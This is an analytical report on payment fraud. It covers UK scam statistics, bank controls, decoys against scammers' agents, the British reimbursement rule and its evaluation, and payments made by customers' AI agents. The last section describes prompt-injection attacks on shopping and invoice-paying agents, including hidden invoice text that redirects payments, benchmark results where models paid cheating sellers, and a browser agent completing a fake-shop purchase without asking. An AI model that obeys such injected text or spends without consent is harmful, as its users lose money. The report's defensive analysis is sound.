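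Fraud involving device tokens was 9.6% lower in the second half of 2025 than a year earlier, and losses from card-number guessing were 16% lower, according to Visa's *Spring 2026 Biannual Threats Report* (2026). Visa also blocked 13% more guessing attacks. If total guessing attacks rose by the same 13%, the average loss per attack fell by about 26%.

These numbers are encouraging, but they come from Visa, which sells the controls. Visa gives percentages without the underlying sums or fraud rates, so it isn't clear how much money they represent. It credits its operations centre with blocking "tens of millions of suspected fraud" without saying whether it means dollars or payments. American Banker describes the 9.6% as a fall in fraud involving compromised authentication, which sounds broader than token fraud.

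Card fraud losses at British online shops rose 9% in 2025 to £250.8 million, the highest total since 2018, when they were £254.4 million. Visa thinks criminals are moving from using stolen credentials to deceiving people, and it says that checks made when a payment is authorised cannot solve the problem of scams on their own.

### Checking the payee's name

Britain's "confirmation of payee" system compares the name a customer types with the name on the receiving account and warns the customer if the two differ. To get past it, a fraudster needs a mule account in a believable name or a story that explains the mismatch. This hinders someone posing as the victim's solicitor much more than a fake furniture seller, who can simply give the victim the name on the account.

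UK Finance makes the same distinction within APP fraud. In "malicious redirection", the victim means to pay a genuine person or organisation, but the money goes elsewhere. In "malicious payee" fraud, the victim pays the intended person, who turns out to be a fraudster. The changes below are calculated from UK Finance's totals.

| Kind of APP fraud | Losses, 2020 | Losses, 2025 | Change in losses | Change in cases |
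|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious redirection (impersonation, invoice, CEO) | £220m | £139m | −37% | −41% |
| Malicious payee (purchase, investment, romance, advance fee) | £201m | £437m | +118% | +104% |

Losses fell for redirection fraud, which a name check can help prevent, and more than doubled for malicious payee fraud, which it can't. This is what one would expect if the check works, but banks' warnings and public campaigns also work best against impersonation, and nobody ran a trial to separate the three effects. Criminals may also have switched from redirection to malicious payee fraud, but that can't explain most of the growth, because malicious payee losses rose by £237 million, nearly three times the fall in redirection losses.

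### Delays, and staff who ask questions

A delay stops the gang from moving the money quickly. More than half the money that reached the Lloyds mule accounts had left within an hour, so holding a payment for an hour at the victim's bank is much more useful than an hour's work after the money has arrived. The gang also has to keep the victim persuaded for longer, but an agent can do that for almost nothing, so delays may become somewhat less effective. They still give the victim time to ask a relative, and the bank time to learn that the receiving account belongs to a mule.

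Neither UK Finance nor Visa publishes the measured effect of delays. The best available evidence on interrupting a payment comes from bank branches. Under the Banking Protocol scheme, staff who suspect that a customer is being defrauded call the police. In April 2025, for example, two vulnerable customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 returned to their branch because the roofers wanted another £15,000. Police arrested the roofers in their van outside.

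The scheme led to 12,034 emergency calls in 2025 and prevented £58.8 million of losses, or about £4,900 per call. APP victims lost £35.8 million through branches in the same year. If all £58.8 million would otherwise have gone to APP fraudsters, staff would have stopped 62% of attempted APP losses in branches. This is the closest figure to an APP prevention rate in the British data, but it is probably too high because some of the calls must have concerned cash or card payments, and the estimate assumes that every customer would have gone on to pay.

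Branches accounted for only 6% of APP losses, compared with 52% for mobile banking, where losses rose 28%. Bank employees don't see customers who pay by mobile. In the worked example, calling every flagged customer would include five-minute calls to 5,000 honest customers, which would take more than 400 hours per million payments. The bank's own AI agent could make those calls cheaply, but customers may not trust them, because banks have spent years teaching customers to distrust callers who say they are from the bank.

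### Behaviour and shared data

Behavioural signals are patterns in how someone uses a device, such as typing rhythm or the route they take through a banking app. A thief with the right password still uses the app differently from the customer, so a stolen login alone is worth less. The closest British measure of the effect is unauthorised remote banking fraud, where losses fell 27% in 2025 and the share of attempted fraud that was stopped, by value, rose from 65% to 70%. The amount stopped fell by 10% because thieves tried to steal about 16% less. UK Finance doesn't say how much behavioural software contributed to these changes, so vendors' claims for it remain unproven.

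Losses through telephone banking fell 53% to £7.9 million. UK Finance partly credits software that recognises customers' voices, which is mildly reassuring about the threat from cloned voices. However, fewer people now bank by phone, which may also explain some of the fall.

In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, the real customer does the typing, so fraud-detection software has to detect hesitation or coaching instead of a stranger. Customers' own shopping agents will make both harder to detect.

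Data from outside the bank can fill some of the gap. Britain's Scam Signal gives banks real-time data from mobile networks, which can show that a customer is on a call while making a transfer. A fraudster who hangs up to avoid detection can no longer direct the victim during the payment. The idea is promising because scams that begin by phone or text cause 28% of APP losses, but UK Finance reports no measured effect. In 2025, UK Finance's intelligence unit also returned 2.77 million stolen card numbers to the banks that issued them. When a bank cancels one of these cards, anyone who bought its number loses what they paid.

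In the best-known test, UK Finance and a major platform, which it doesn't name, examined whether shared intelligence could improve advert screening, and detection of fraudulent adverts rose 30%. The benefit depends on how many the platform was catching before. If it had been catching 10% of fraudulent adverts, it would now catch 13%, and 3% fewer would reach users. If it had been catching 60%, it would now catch 78%, and 45% fewer would reach users. UK Finance also doesn't say how many honest adverts the platform blocked, or whether anyone lost less money. Still, if a fraudulent advert never appears, the bank doesn't have to score the payment it could have led to.

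The specialist police unit for card crime, which the banks fund, says it saved £273 million by preventing fraud in 2025, up from £64.9 million in 2024. The 2025 figure is about a quarter of all the savings it has claimed since 2004, so one or two large cases, or a change in how the unit estimates savings, could account for much of the increase.

### Making a scammer's agent waste computation

All of these controls act on the payment or the advert, but researchers have also begun to use agents against the scammers themselves. A gang that uses models pays for every token, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. *Your Token Is Gone* (Xing, Wang and Yu, 2026) proposes making a suspected scam agent use as many tokens as possible. The defender gives away no personal information and asks for work that the agent can never complete acceptably. The test task was based on the Riemann hypothesis,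 then an open problem in mathematics. The model produced an attempt, found fatal flaws in it and started again.

One experiment ran Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on one graphics card in three arrangements, for 50 rounds each. The baselines were a single plain reply (536 tokens) and 50 rounds of a generic request to continue.

| Arrangement of the target system | Tokens used, tailored task | Multiple of one plain reply | Tokens used, generic request |
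|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1,333,546 | 2,487 | 1,310,624 |
| Manager, two workers and an auditor | 866,520 | 1,616 | 1,297,106 |
| Three equal agents who must agree | 304,447 | 568 | 1,317,531 |

The large multiples come from comparing 50 rounds with one reply, so any long conversation would produce them. The generic request used more tokens than the tailored task in two of the three arrangements. But the tailored tasks took longer to run in all three, which matters to a gang that uses its own hardware.

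One decoy kept the single agent busy for 98 minutes, which would cost the gang about 65 cents if a comparable graphics card rents for 40 cents an hour. The model-run furniture scam made $230 from 1,000 targets, so about 350 such decoys would wipe out the profit.

A gang could avoid most of this token use by limiting conversation length. After five rounds the single agent had used 6,976 tokens, about 0.5% of its eventual total. The simulated buyers who paid Squire's sellers typically did so by the third turn. Romance scams need far longer conversations, so they would be harder to protect this way.

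The experiment also differs from a real scam. The model was working on mathematics, not trying to get money from anyone, and an agent trying to collect a payment might just change the subject. In the two multi-agent setups, the researchers supplied an auditor that kept rejecting the work or committee members with conflicting demands. A defender who can only send messages can't add such agents to a gang's software. Xing and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that fewer scams would succeed.

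### Posing as victims

Decoys that ask for account details have better evidence behind them because researchers have tested them on real criminals. Siadati and colleagues' system got an account from 17.7% of the scammers it wrote to. In *The Imitation Game*, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a language model pose as a customer of people selling video sex chats on Telegram, a trade that criminals also use for blackmail. Of 53 sellers contacted, 30 disclosed at least one way to pay, eight broke off early and 15 never replied. The model collected 62 payment details, 42% of them in images that the system needed text-recognition software to read.

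Yao and colleagues present the 30 conversations as evidence that the model passed for human. The test wasn't demanding, because sellers have good reason to tell any customer how to pay, and people checked each message before it was sent. The median conversation lasted three rounds, which takes up very little of a criminal's time. The method looks more useful for finding accounts to close than for keeping scammers busy.

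The simulation by Satyam and colleagues supports the same conclusion. When decoys made up 5% of the gang's contacts, 39% of them obtained a mule account. At 80%, the gang abandoned most conversations early and only 3.5% of decoys succeeded. The total number of accounts exposed peaked when decoys were about 45% of contacts, below the 55% to 60% at which scamming became unprofitable. As long as real decoys are rare, they can't reduce a gang's profits much by wasting its time, but each one should find accounts more easily because scammers don't expect it.

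### Scammers who screen out decoys

Scammers' agents are likely to learn to recognise decoys, perhaps from the timing of their answers or from inconsistencies in their stories. In the simulation, the share of decoys that obtained an account fell from 22.9% to 2.4% as the gang's detection improved from its baseline to perfect reading of the available cues. The decline was greatest for decoys that pressed for account details, which were initially more than twice as productive as patient ones but lost nearly all of that advantage after a modest improvement in detection.

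When decoys became more like real victims and the gang's detection stayed at its baseline, the decoys' success rate rose to 51.8%. When both sides improved, it rose to 36.7%. Satyam and colleagues conclude that the arms race favours the defender, but they chose the size of each improvement's effect, and in their model better detection can't undo good mimicry. Real decoys also don't pay, however fluent their conversation, so a gang could ask for a small payment to an expendable account before it reveals a better one.

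Screening also costs the gang money because it turns away some real victims, just as a bank's fraud checks block some honest customers. In the $70 furniture scam, a paying victim is worth $24.50 to the gang after the banks' and mules' shares, and a mule account costs $200. The gang can therefore lose eight paying victims for each decoy it catches and still save money. If the payment were $10,000 and the shares stayed the same, a victim would be worth $3,500, and losing one would cost as much as replacing 17 accounts. An exposed account may also hold other victims' money, which gives the gang more reason to screen carefully. Even so, gangs that take large sums lose more when they turn away a real victim, so decoys will probably remain effective against them for longer.

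## Effects of making banks reimburse scam victims

A bank that can leave a scam loss with its customer has little financial reason to pay for better controls. The economic case for a reimbursement rule is that the law should put the loss on whoever can prevent it at the lowest cost, because they will then have a reason to do so. Refunds don't reduce the fraudster's profit, so they reduce fraud only if they lead banks to stop more payments or close mule accounts sooner.

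A bank gains from stopping smaller frauds when it bears more of the loss. In the earlier screening example, a bank that bore the whole loss gained by stopping frauds of more than £312, while one that bore half would gain only above £625. A bank that bore none would screen payments only to satisfy its customers and regulator.

Critics say that customers who know they will get their money back may take less care, which economists call moral hazard, and that some people will invent scams to claim reimbursement. They also say a rule that makes only banks pay gives social media companies and phone networks no financial incentive to stop scams that begin on their services.

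### The British rule of October 2024

Britain offers the best natural experiment because a compulsory rule replaced a voluntary code nationwide on 7 October 2024. Under the 2019 code, most large banks promised to refund victims who had taken reasonable care. Frontier Economics reports that signatories refunded 68% of their customers' losses in 2023, while other firms refunded 17%. The victim's bank normally paid the whole refund, with no contribution from the bank that held the mule account.

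The new rule protects individuals, very small businesses and small charities who send money to another UK account by Faster Payments. The Bank of England wrote similar rules for CHAPS, a system used mostly for large same-day transfers. The victim's bank must normally pay within five business days, though it can pause the deadline to gather information. It then recovers half from the receiving bank. The regulator first set the limit at £415,000 per claim, according to FF News, but lowered it to £85,000 before the rule began. The lower limit still covers more than 99% of eligible claims and 95% of their value.

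A bank can refuse to reimburse a customer who was grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a clear warning, or who reports the scam more than 13 months after the last payment. It can't use the negligence exception against someone whose vulnerability made the scam harder to resist. The rule excludes international payments, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, transfers within one bank, most transfers between a customer's own accounts, and ordinary disputes about poor goods.

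Banks may also deduct up to £100 from each refund, unless the customer is vulnerable in that sense. The deduction is at most 1% of a £10,000 loss, but it can cancel the whole refund for a scam as small as the $70 furniture one. When it does, the bank pays nothing and has no direct financial reason to stop the scam. According to Frontier, firms that had signed the old code made a deduction in 53% of cases, and other firms did so in 93%.

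The biggest change was for receiving banks. A bank whose mule account took in ten refundable payments of £700 used to owe nothing, and now owes half the total, £3,500, before any deductions. For a bank that already refunded its own customers in full, the rule halved the cost of each refund, which may have weakened its reason to screen outgoing payments.

### How Frontier measured the effect

The Payment Systems Regulator commissioned the evaluation of its own policy and used its legal powers to obtain monthly records for April 2023 to September 2025 from 23 firms that handle about 95% of Faster Payments. Frontier also drew on 25 interviews and a voluntary survey with 15 responses.

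The evaluation has no control group, because the rule reached every firm at once and Frontier judged other countries too different to serve as one. It compared periods instead, with a regression on monthly losses:

losses = a + b₁ × (January–September 2024) + b₂ × (October 2024 onwards) + summer effects + error

Each bracket equals 1 in the months it covers and 0 in all others. The constant a is the typical monthly loss from April to December 2023, and b₂ is the change after the rule began. The middle period has its own term because firms knew the final rules by December 2023 and could prepare. The model also has summer terms, for June to September, because losses peaked every summer.

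Monthly losses were £6.1 million (21%) lower after the rule began, or £73 million a year. Other reasonable ways of treating the middle period and the summer months give £66 million to £92 million a year. A fall this consistent is very unlikely to be ordinary monthly variation (p < 0.0001), but the test doesn't show whether the rule caused it.

Frontier dated each scam by when the victim paid and counted only losses reported within six months, so that recent scams would be comparable with older ones. The series ends in September 2025, but firms supplied their records between December 2025 and February 2026, less than six months later, so the evaluation may undercount losses from the last few months.

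The average number of scam payments fell from 39,600 a month to 34,700. At 1.7 payments per scam, that is about 34,800 fewer scams a year. But the monthly number later rebounded, reaching 44,600 in June 2025, above its 2023 peak. Payments in purchase scams have risen by more than 10% since the rule began, and payments in advance fee scams are about 2.5 times their earlier level. One firm described prevention of small single payments as "almost non-existent", since alerts on them would overwhelm its staff. Agents should make these scams cheaper, and the rule seems to have done least to reduce them.

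### Whether the rule caused the fall

Firms with the worst records improved most. The five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their payments cut their rates by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut theirs by 23% at most. On the sending side, the five worst firms cut their rates by 43% to 88%, while changes at the five best ranged from a 36% fall to a 64% rise. Frontier takes this as evidence that the rule worked, because firms with more fraud had more to pay. Some of the pattern would have appeared anyway, since a firm that has had an unusually bad nine months tends to do better afterwards.

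The firms' accounts of what they changed are more persuasive. Twenty reported new or better monitoring of outgoing payments, and some receiving banks began using intelligence from decoys who pose as victims. One large bank spent £3.6 million on fraud staff and says it now detects 53% of scam value before the payment completes. UK Finance doesn't publish a comparable figure for the industry. Another firm raised its weekly alerts by 207% and prevented 193% more fraud by value, so each extra alert prevented nearly as much fraud on average as the old ones. A third bank added a notice to its app showing whether the bank is really on the phone, and reports of bank impersonation scams fell by more than 70%.

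The firms reported these successes themselves, and several said they would have made some of the investment without the rule. The Payment Systems Regulator nonetheless announced that losses had fallen by £73 million a year "due to the policy". Frontier concluded more cautiously that the rule caused at least part of the fall.

### Who gets refunded

The share of losses to authorised push payment (APP) fraud that firms refunded rose from 54% to 65%. It rose from 64% to 73% at firms that had signed the old code, and from 16% to 35% at the others. Rates at individual firms ranged from 21% to 94%, though some of that spread comes from differences in what firms record. One firm refused more than a quarter of its claims for lack of caution, while others never used that exception.

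The Payment Systems Regulator says firms now refund 97% of in-scope claims, but that figure leaves out payments the rule doesn't cover. UK Finance's figure for all APP fraud in 2025 is 61%, or £354.3 million, according to its press release as reproduced in Verafin's *Fraud remains a national security threat as criminals steal almost £1.3 billion*. The 61% is the better guide for a victim who doesn't know whether the rule covers their payment.

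Many scam victims never try to get their money back. In a survey for the Payment Systems Regulator, more than a third of victims said they had received nothing, and around half of those had not tried to recover any money. This matters for prevention as well as fairness, because banks have less financial incentive to prevent losses that victims don't claim.

### Careless customers and false claims

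Frontier found no significant sign that customers had become careless. Banks rejected only 3% of claims by value for lack of caution. The share of claims from people who had claimed before kept rising after the rule, but no faster than before. In January 2025 only 24% of consumers knew about the policy, and people are unlikely to take risks because of a protection they haven't heard of.

The low awareness also makes this a weak test, since carelessness could grow as more people learn about the rule. Among consumers whom a bank had already refunded, 53% were confident of getting their money back again, compared with 25% of those who had never been victims. Some banks worry most about small purchases. One complained that "the incentive for customers to be cautious has been taken away". Purchase scams are among the kinds that grew, but an increase in fake sellers would also cause that, and the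 data can't show which explanation is right.

Evidence of false claims is a little stronger. Suspected cases rose from about 1,500 to 2,600 a quarter, and their total value rose from £2.4 million to £2.8 million, so the average fell from £1,600 to about £1,080. One group of mid-sized and large firms that had stayed outside the old code accounted for the whole increase. Confirmed false claims are 0.5% of claims by value, but banks say a customer's first false claim is hard to disprove in the time allowed.

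### Fraud that moved outside the rule

Consumers' losses from APP payments to foreign accounts were steady from 2020 to 2023, then rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, while claims rose from 3,200 to 11,900. Losses on payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from roughly £59 million to £153 million, an estimate scaled up from 13 firms. The rise in crypto losses began before the regulator had settled the reimbursement rule. Many firms include these payments in their ordinary APP figures, so adding the £153 million to the other totals would count much of it twice.

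The timing of the rise in international fraud fits displacement well. A receiving bank in Britain now pays when scam money reaches its mule accounts, while a foreign bank doesn't, so gangs have reason to collect abroad. Frontier also cites a 2025 paper by Balasubramaniam, Mosk and Uettwiller, who studied 1.19 million posts on criminal forums and found more discussion of ways around controls after firms deployed new anti-fraud technology. Some of the growth would have happened without the rule, but nobody has measured how much.

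### The net benefit

Frontier calculates a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million a year by subtracting payment firms' extra costs of £44 million to £56 million a year, mostly for detection and prevention, from the £73 million fall in fraud. It excludes refunds because they only move money from banks to victims.

This calculation assumes that the rule caused the entire £73 million fall. At these costs, the rule pays for itself only if it caused at least 60% to 77% of that fall. Frontier argues that its estimate is conservative, because growth in online payments and in criminals' use of AI would probably have increased fraud without the rule. That is plausible, but no data can confirm it.

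A wider calculation adds £18 million for scams that victims had not yet reported, then subtracts the whole £39 million rise in international losses. The result ranges from a net loss of £4 million to a net gain of £8 million. Attributing all the international growth to the rule overstates its effect, but the headline range excludes displacement. The rule probably about broke even in its first year, before counting the distress that victims were spared.

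### Why UK Finance's totals rose

UK Finance reported a 19% rise in APP losses for 2025, which seems to contradict a 21% fall. The two figures measure different things.

| | Frontier | UK Finance |
|---|---|---|
| Date of a loss | When the victim paid | When the bank closed the case |
| Payments | Consumers' Faster Payments within the UK | All APP fraud, including business, international and same-bank payments |
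| Periods compared | October 2024–September 2025 with April–December 2023 | 2025 with 2024 |
| Change in losses | Down 21% | Up 19% |

Annual loss figures depend most on whether they count scams by when they happened or when banks closed the cases. In 2025, banks closed consumers' Faster Payments cases worth £461 million, but Frontier estimates that scams carried out that year cost about £350 million. Much of the gap would be older scams, particularly investment scams, which victims can take 18 months or more to report.

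Delay doesn't explain the whole difference. When Frontier sorted its records by claim date, they matched UK Finance's well. But even without investment scams, claims in UK Finance's data were 21% higher in the second half of 2025 than in the second half of 2023. Most of the remaining scams come to light fairly quickly, so a fall in scams should have brought a fall in these claims. The rebound in summer 2025, which a yearly average partly hides, accounts for some of the difference.

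Newer data also suggest that the improvement has faded. Refunds under the rule reached £72.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, the highest yet, according to Plenitude Consulting's *PSR Publishes Q1 2026 APP Scams Reimbursement Dashboard* (2026). They had totaled about £60 million in the last three months of Frontier's data. Business Quarter reported that all APP losses were 22% higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, even though a clearing backlog should have been pulling them down. Neither source estimates what would have happened without the rule, so it may still be reducing fraud.

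UK Finance makes the fair points that Frontier's method under-reports romance and investment scams, and that a refund doesn't undo the psychological harm to a victim. Its press release also says that reimbursement "alone cannot stop criminals", because organised crime keeps the money. That is true of the refund itself but overlooks the rule's effect on banks. UK Finance's own members told Frontier that the rule had sped up their investment in prevention.

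### Other countries' designs

In June 2026 Seers, reporting for Reuters, described Britain as the only country that requires reimbursement for victims of APP fraud. Other governments require refunds only when a firm is at fault, or only for particular kinds of deception.

| Place | Losses covered | Who may have to pay | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Bank transfers by deceived customers | Sending and receiving banks, half each | Unless an exception applies |
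| Singapore | Phishing, where criminals use stolen login details | Bank, then phone company | If the firm failed a listed duty |
| Australia | Scams involving the sectors that government designates | Bank, phone company or online platform | If the firm broke its duties |
| European Union, text agreed in November 2025 | Payments to criminals posing as the customer's bank | Bank, which may recover money from a platform | If the customer reports promptly |
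| United States | Transfers that the customer did not authorise | Customer's bank | If the customer reports in time |

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in effect since December 2024, requires banks to alert customers to outgoing payments and phone companies to block suspicious texts, among other duties. If the bank failed a duty, it pays for the loss. If only the phone company failed, the phone company pays, and if both complied, the victim bears the loss. The framework excludes victims who made the payment themselves, as in most romance and investment scams, so it probably explains little of the recent fall in Singapore's losses. A separate law that took effect in July 2025 lets police restrict the bank account of someone who won't believe they are being scammed.

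Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which parliament passed in February 2025, requires designated firms to prevent, detect, report and disrupt scams, with fines that can exceed A$50 million. A victim can seek compensation through a firm's complaints process and then an ombudsman, but has no automatic right to a refund. Sharing duties between banks, phone companies and platforms addresses the objection that banks pay for other firms' failures, but it can also delay compensation while the firms dispute who is responsible.

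The EU's Payment Services Regulation would make banks refund customers deceived by criminals posing as their bank, and would make banks liable if they lack proper fraud controls. An online platform could owe money to the bank if it failed to remove fraudulent content after being told about it. These duties begin after a transition period.

In the United States, Regulation E covers transfers that someone else starts without the customer's authority. Its official commentary includes transfers by a criminal who obtained the customer's access details through fraud. A bank normally has to refund $1,000 that a criminal moves after talking a customer out of a passcode, but not $1,000 that the criminal persuades the customer to send. American banks therefore have a direct financial reason to stop criminals from using stolen logins, and a much weaker one to stop them from persuading customers to send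 money, which is the part of the fraud that AI makes cheaper.

### If scam attempts become nearly free

If a firm is liable only when it fails to carry out listed duties, it has no further reason to improve once it has complied. If scam attempts rise tenfold and the duties stay the same, the firm's costs barely change and victims bear most of the added losses. Regulators can update the list, but gangs can change their methods faster. If a bank must refund victims automatically, its costs rise with its customers' losses, so its incentive to prevent scams grows without a rule change.

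Automatic refunds could strain smaller firms. At one firm, refund costs rose by 2.6% of revenue in the rule's first year, even though fraud did not surge. The rule also adds £13 million to £14 million a year in administration and reporting costs. Firms refund about 240,000 victims a year, so this is roughly £55 per refund, and investigating a £50 claim could cost more than paying it.

Charging receiving banks is the part of the British design most likely to keep working. Small scams depend on cheap accounts that last for several payments, and a bank that pays half of every refund has a reason to close those accounts early, however many messages scammers can send. The rules exclude payments sent abroad or to a crypto exchange, which removes that reason, so these exclusions will matter more as fraud grows.

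Most APP scams start online, before a bank is involved, but the regulator's figures cited by Frontier show that these scams account for only 30% of the money lost. Which? reports that UK Finance wants technology and phone companies to contribute financially. If platforms paid 30% of the money lost, they would have little reason to act against fake sellers who take £50 at a time. A fixed charge per confirmed scam would work better against small, numerous frauds. The EU's approach, which depends on someone reporting the content first, would do little about a seller profile that disappears after ten sales.

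Britain's Payment Systems Regulator planned a formal consultation on its reimbursement rule for December 2026, according to its *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026). Dropping the £100 deduction would give banks a financial reason to prevent the smallest scams. Paying those claims without investigation would reduce administrative costs, but it would also make false claims much easier, since a model can invent a conversation with a fake seller as easily as it can conduct a real one. Banks would probably need to limit the number of uninvestigated refunds per customer.

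## Payments made by customers' own AI agents

The rules on who bears a fraud loss assume that a person ordered the payment. That assumption is doubtful when a customer's agent pays, because the customer sets a goal and the software chooses whom to pay. A fraudster can deceive the software without ever contacting the customer.

### Copycat shops and altered invoices

The British shoe chain Russell & Bromley went into insolvency administration in January 2026. The retailer Next bought the brand, the old website closed, and fraudsters put up copycat sites to catch people still looking for the brand. According to RUSI, ChatGPT's answers to shopping questions featured some of the fake sites by June, when Ask Silver, a service that checks suspected scams, reported the problem.

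ChatGPT only gave advice here, and anyone who bought from a copycat made the payment themselves. The main change was that finding victims cost less. Fake shops usually have to advertise, but ChatGPT sent them people who had already decided to buy, with what looked like a recommendation. The case shows that fraud can reach shoppers this way, but not how often, because RUSI doesn't say how many lost money.

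If the assistant can also pay, the customer no longer sees the final payment step. In a hypothetical example from RUSI, a very small business has an agent that settles routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden text telling the agent to use new bank details, and it does so without the owner clicking or approving anything. Criminals already redirect invoice payments by deceiving people, at an average of £17,900 per British case in 2025. A careful bookkeeper might ring the supplier before paying that much, but is less likely to ring about a £900 bill that software has already paid.

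The profit formula gives a rough idea of when this attack would be profitable. If banks and mules take the same shares as in the furniture example, the fraudster keeps £315 of a £900 invoice. If the hidden text works on 1% of the agents that read it, an email to a firm with a paying agent is worth £3.15. If only one firm in 100 has such an agent, the average email is worth about 3p, roughly what Heiding and colleagues' automated personal emails cost. The attack would barely be profitable while few firms delegate payments, but very profitable once many do. A mass-mailed invoice could cost much less than a personal email, so the attack would become profitable sooner.

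AI agents also resemble each other far more than human victims do. Millions of customers may use the same agent, so hidden text that works on one copy will probably work on the others until the developer fixes the flaw. A fraudster can test the text on a private copy without risking a report to a bank. The similarity also helps defenders, because one fix protects every customer who uses the agent at once, which a public awareness campaign cannot do.

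### Attacks on agents in tests

In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers simulated a market in which customers' agents looked for a business, exchanged messages with several and paid one. Some businesses cheated with fake credentials, false claims of popularity or prompt injection. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack. OpenAI's GPT-4o and two small open models sent all their payments to the cheating business when it used prompt injection. These models are now old, so the gap between them is more informative than their individual results. A developer who picks a cheaper model for a shopping agent may make the agent much easier to defraud.

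*AgentDojo*, a 2024 benchmark from researchers at ETH Zurich and Invariant Labs, contains 629 attack cases in which an agent doing a task, such as managing an online bank account, reads data containing malicious instructions. The attacks succeeded against the best agents in fewer than 25% of cases, and adding a separate detector reduced that to 8%.

Anthropic tested its own browsing agent in a similar way and reported in August 2025 that attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% with them. That November it reported a success rate of about 1% for a newer model, against an attacker who could try repeatedly. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results because it sells the agent, but its figures are specific, and it described the remaining 1% as a meaningful risk.

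That seems right, because the model-run furniture scam was profitable at a 1% response rate, and a web page with hidden text costs its owner nothing extra per visit. But these percentages can't be converted directly into stolen money, because the tests counted any success for the attacker, including leaked data and deleted emails, and didn't include the bank, which might stop the payment.

A fake shop can defraud an AI agent without hidden text. In August 2025 the security company Guardio built an imitation Walmart shop and told Perplexity's Comet browser to buy an Apple Watch there. In some runs Comet filled in the saved address and card details and completed the purchase without asking. In others it treated the site as suspicious and stopped. Guardio sells protection against malicious sites, so it had an interest in the outcome of this demonstration. The scenario resembles the Russell &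 Bromley case, except that the agent made the purchase instead of the shopper.

Agents may also make the warnings that banks show before a payment less effective. In Squire's furniture test, Meta's model, acting as the buyer, treated genuine fraud warnings as prompt injections in 35 conversations. A bank's warning resembles a prompt injection because it is also text that interrupts the agent's task. An agent that ignores such text is harder to hijack but also harder to warn. Banks could avoid this problem by sending warnings to the customer's phone or through a separate channel that the agent can verify.

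### Why an honest agent looks like a thief

An agent that runs in its developer's data centre gives a bank's fraud scoring none of the usual signals to compare with the customer's history. The device is a server, the location is the data centre, and there is no typing rhythm to measure. The agent may also buy from an unfamiliar shop at three in the morning. To the bank, a payment made by a criminal's bot with a stolen password looks much the same.

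Banks can refuse such payments and annoy customers who wanted them, or approve them with what American Banker calls degraded risk signals and accept more fraud. In the earlier screening example, a bank raised about 5,000 false alarms per million payments. If customers' agents made 1% of those payments and the software flagged half of the agents' payments, the bank would raise about 9,950 false alarms to stop 80 frauds. The smallest fraud worth stopping would rise from £312 to about £620.

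Exempting agents from these checks would be worse, because a criminal would then only have to look like an agent, which is easier than impersonating a particular customer.

The volumes are still small. John Lewis, the British department store, says AI agents account for 2.5% of searches, up from 0.3% a year earlier, according to RUSI. But CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026) relays an Axios report that major US banks had detected activity in customers' accounts by outside agents they had never vetted. In many cases the customer had given the agent a username and password, which breaks the bank's terms. A bank that sees only a correct password can't tell whether the customer shared it or a thief stole it.

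### Signing a permission

Payment companies want agents to carry proof of who sent them and what they may do. Most schemes for this rely on digital signatures. The customer's phone signs a message with a secret key, which is a very long number. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the message came from that phone and that nobody has changed it since, but can't use that key to forge a signature.

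Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open standard for applying this to purchases by agents. Google published it in September 2025 with the support of more than 60 companies, including Mastercard, PayPal and American Express. AP2's signed records are called "mandates", and they work differently depending on whether the customer is present when the purchase is completed.

If the customer is present, the agent assembles a basket, and the shop signs it to guarantee the contents and the price. The customer then reviews and signs it too. If the customer will be absent, they sign an "intent mandate" in advance, with limits such as a pair of running shoes in a certain size, for less than £100, by Friday. In both cases, the card network and the bank also receive a record showing that an agent was involved and whether the customer was present. The bank can therefore score the payment as an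 agent's, instead of treating it as suspicious because it came from a data centre.

The agent also has to identify itself. With Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, shops use cryptographic signatures to verify that an agent is legitimate, according to American Banker. Mastercard's Agent Pay links each agent to one cardholder through the token system that already protects phone payments. Visa also gives agents tokens in place of real card numbers, so if a malicious page tricks an agent into revealing its payment details, the thief gets only a token. FIS, which supplies software to banks, launched a service in January that gives banks "know your agent" data alongside the card details.

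| What someone needs to know | Evidence | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the customer give permission? | The customer's signature | Bank and card network |
| Does the purchase fit the permission? | Signed limits, compared with the basket | Whoever receives both records |
| Is this a recognised agent? | The agent's own signature | Shop |
| Does the agent belong to this cardholder? | A token issued for that agent and card | Card network and bank |
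| Is the seller honest? | None | Nobody |

These schemes overlap, and a shop may have to support several of them. EMVCo, the body through which the card networks jointly maintain chip card specifications, is trying to make them more consistent. In September 2026 it released a draft called "EMV Agentic Payments—Framework for Specifications" and invited comments until the end of the month. Digital Transactions' *EMVCo's Effort to Reinforce Trust in Card-Based Agentic Commerce* (2026) describes the draft as a foundation for possible specifications, so it doesn't yet give banks or shops rules to follow.

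EMVCo's draft concentrates on the hard cases, where "intent needs to be managed over time". Signing a basket approves one purchase at one moment, but a customer who tells an agent on Monday to buy a flight when the price drops may change plans on Wednesday, before the agent finds a fare on Thursday. A signature alone doesn't store the permission, let the customer cancel it or make sure every party hears about the cancellation. It also doesn't track total spending, so three shops that each check a £200 permission separately could accept £600 of purchases. Someone has to do all of these things.

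### Frauds with valid signatures

Signed permission works best against unauthorised fraud. A thief with a stolen card number couldn't produce the customer's signature, and a bot couldn't pass itself off as a recognised agent without that agent's key. Signed permission also helps against false claims, since a customer who signed a basket would struggle to deny ordering it.

It does little against a dishonest seller. If the agent buys from a copycat shoe shop for less than the agreed price, the customer gave permission, the agent is genuine, and the basket is within the limits. The fraudulent shop can also sign the basket, because a signature proves only that the shop made the offer. Banks and card networks would still have to find fake merchants, as they do now.

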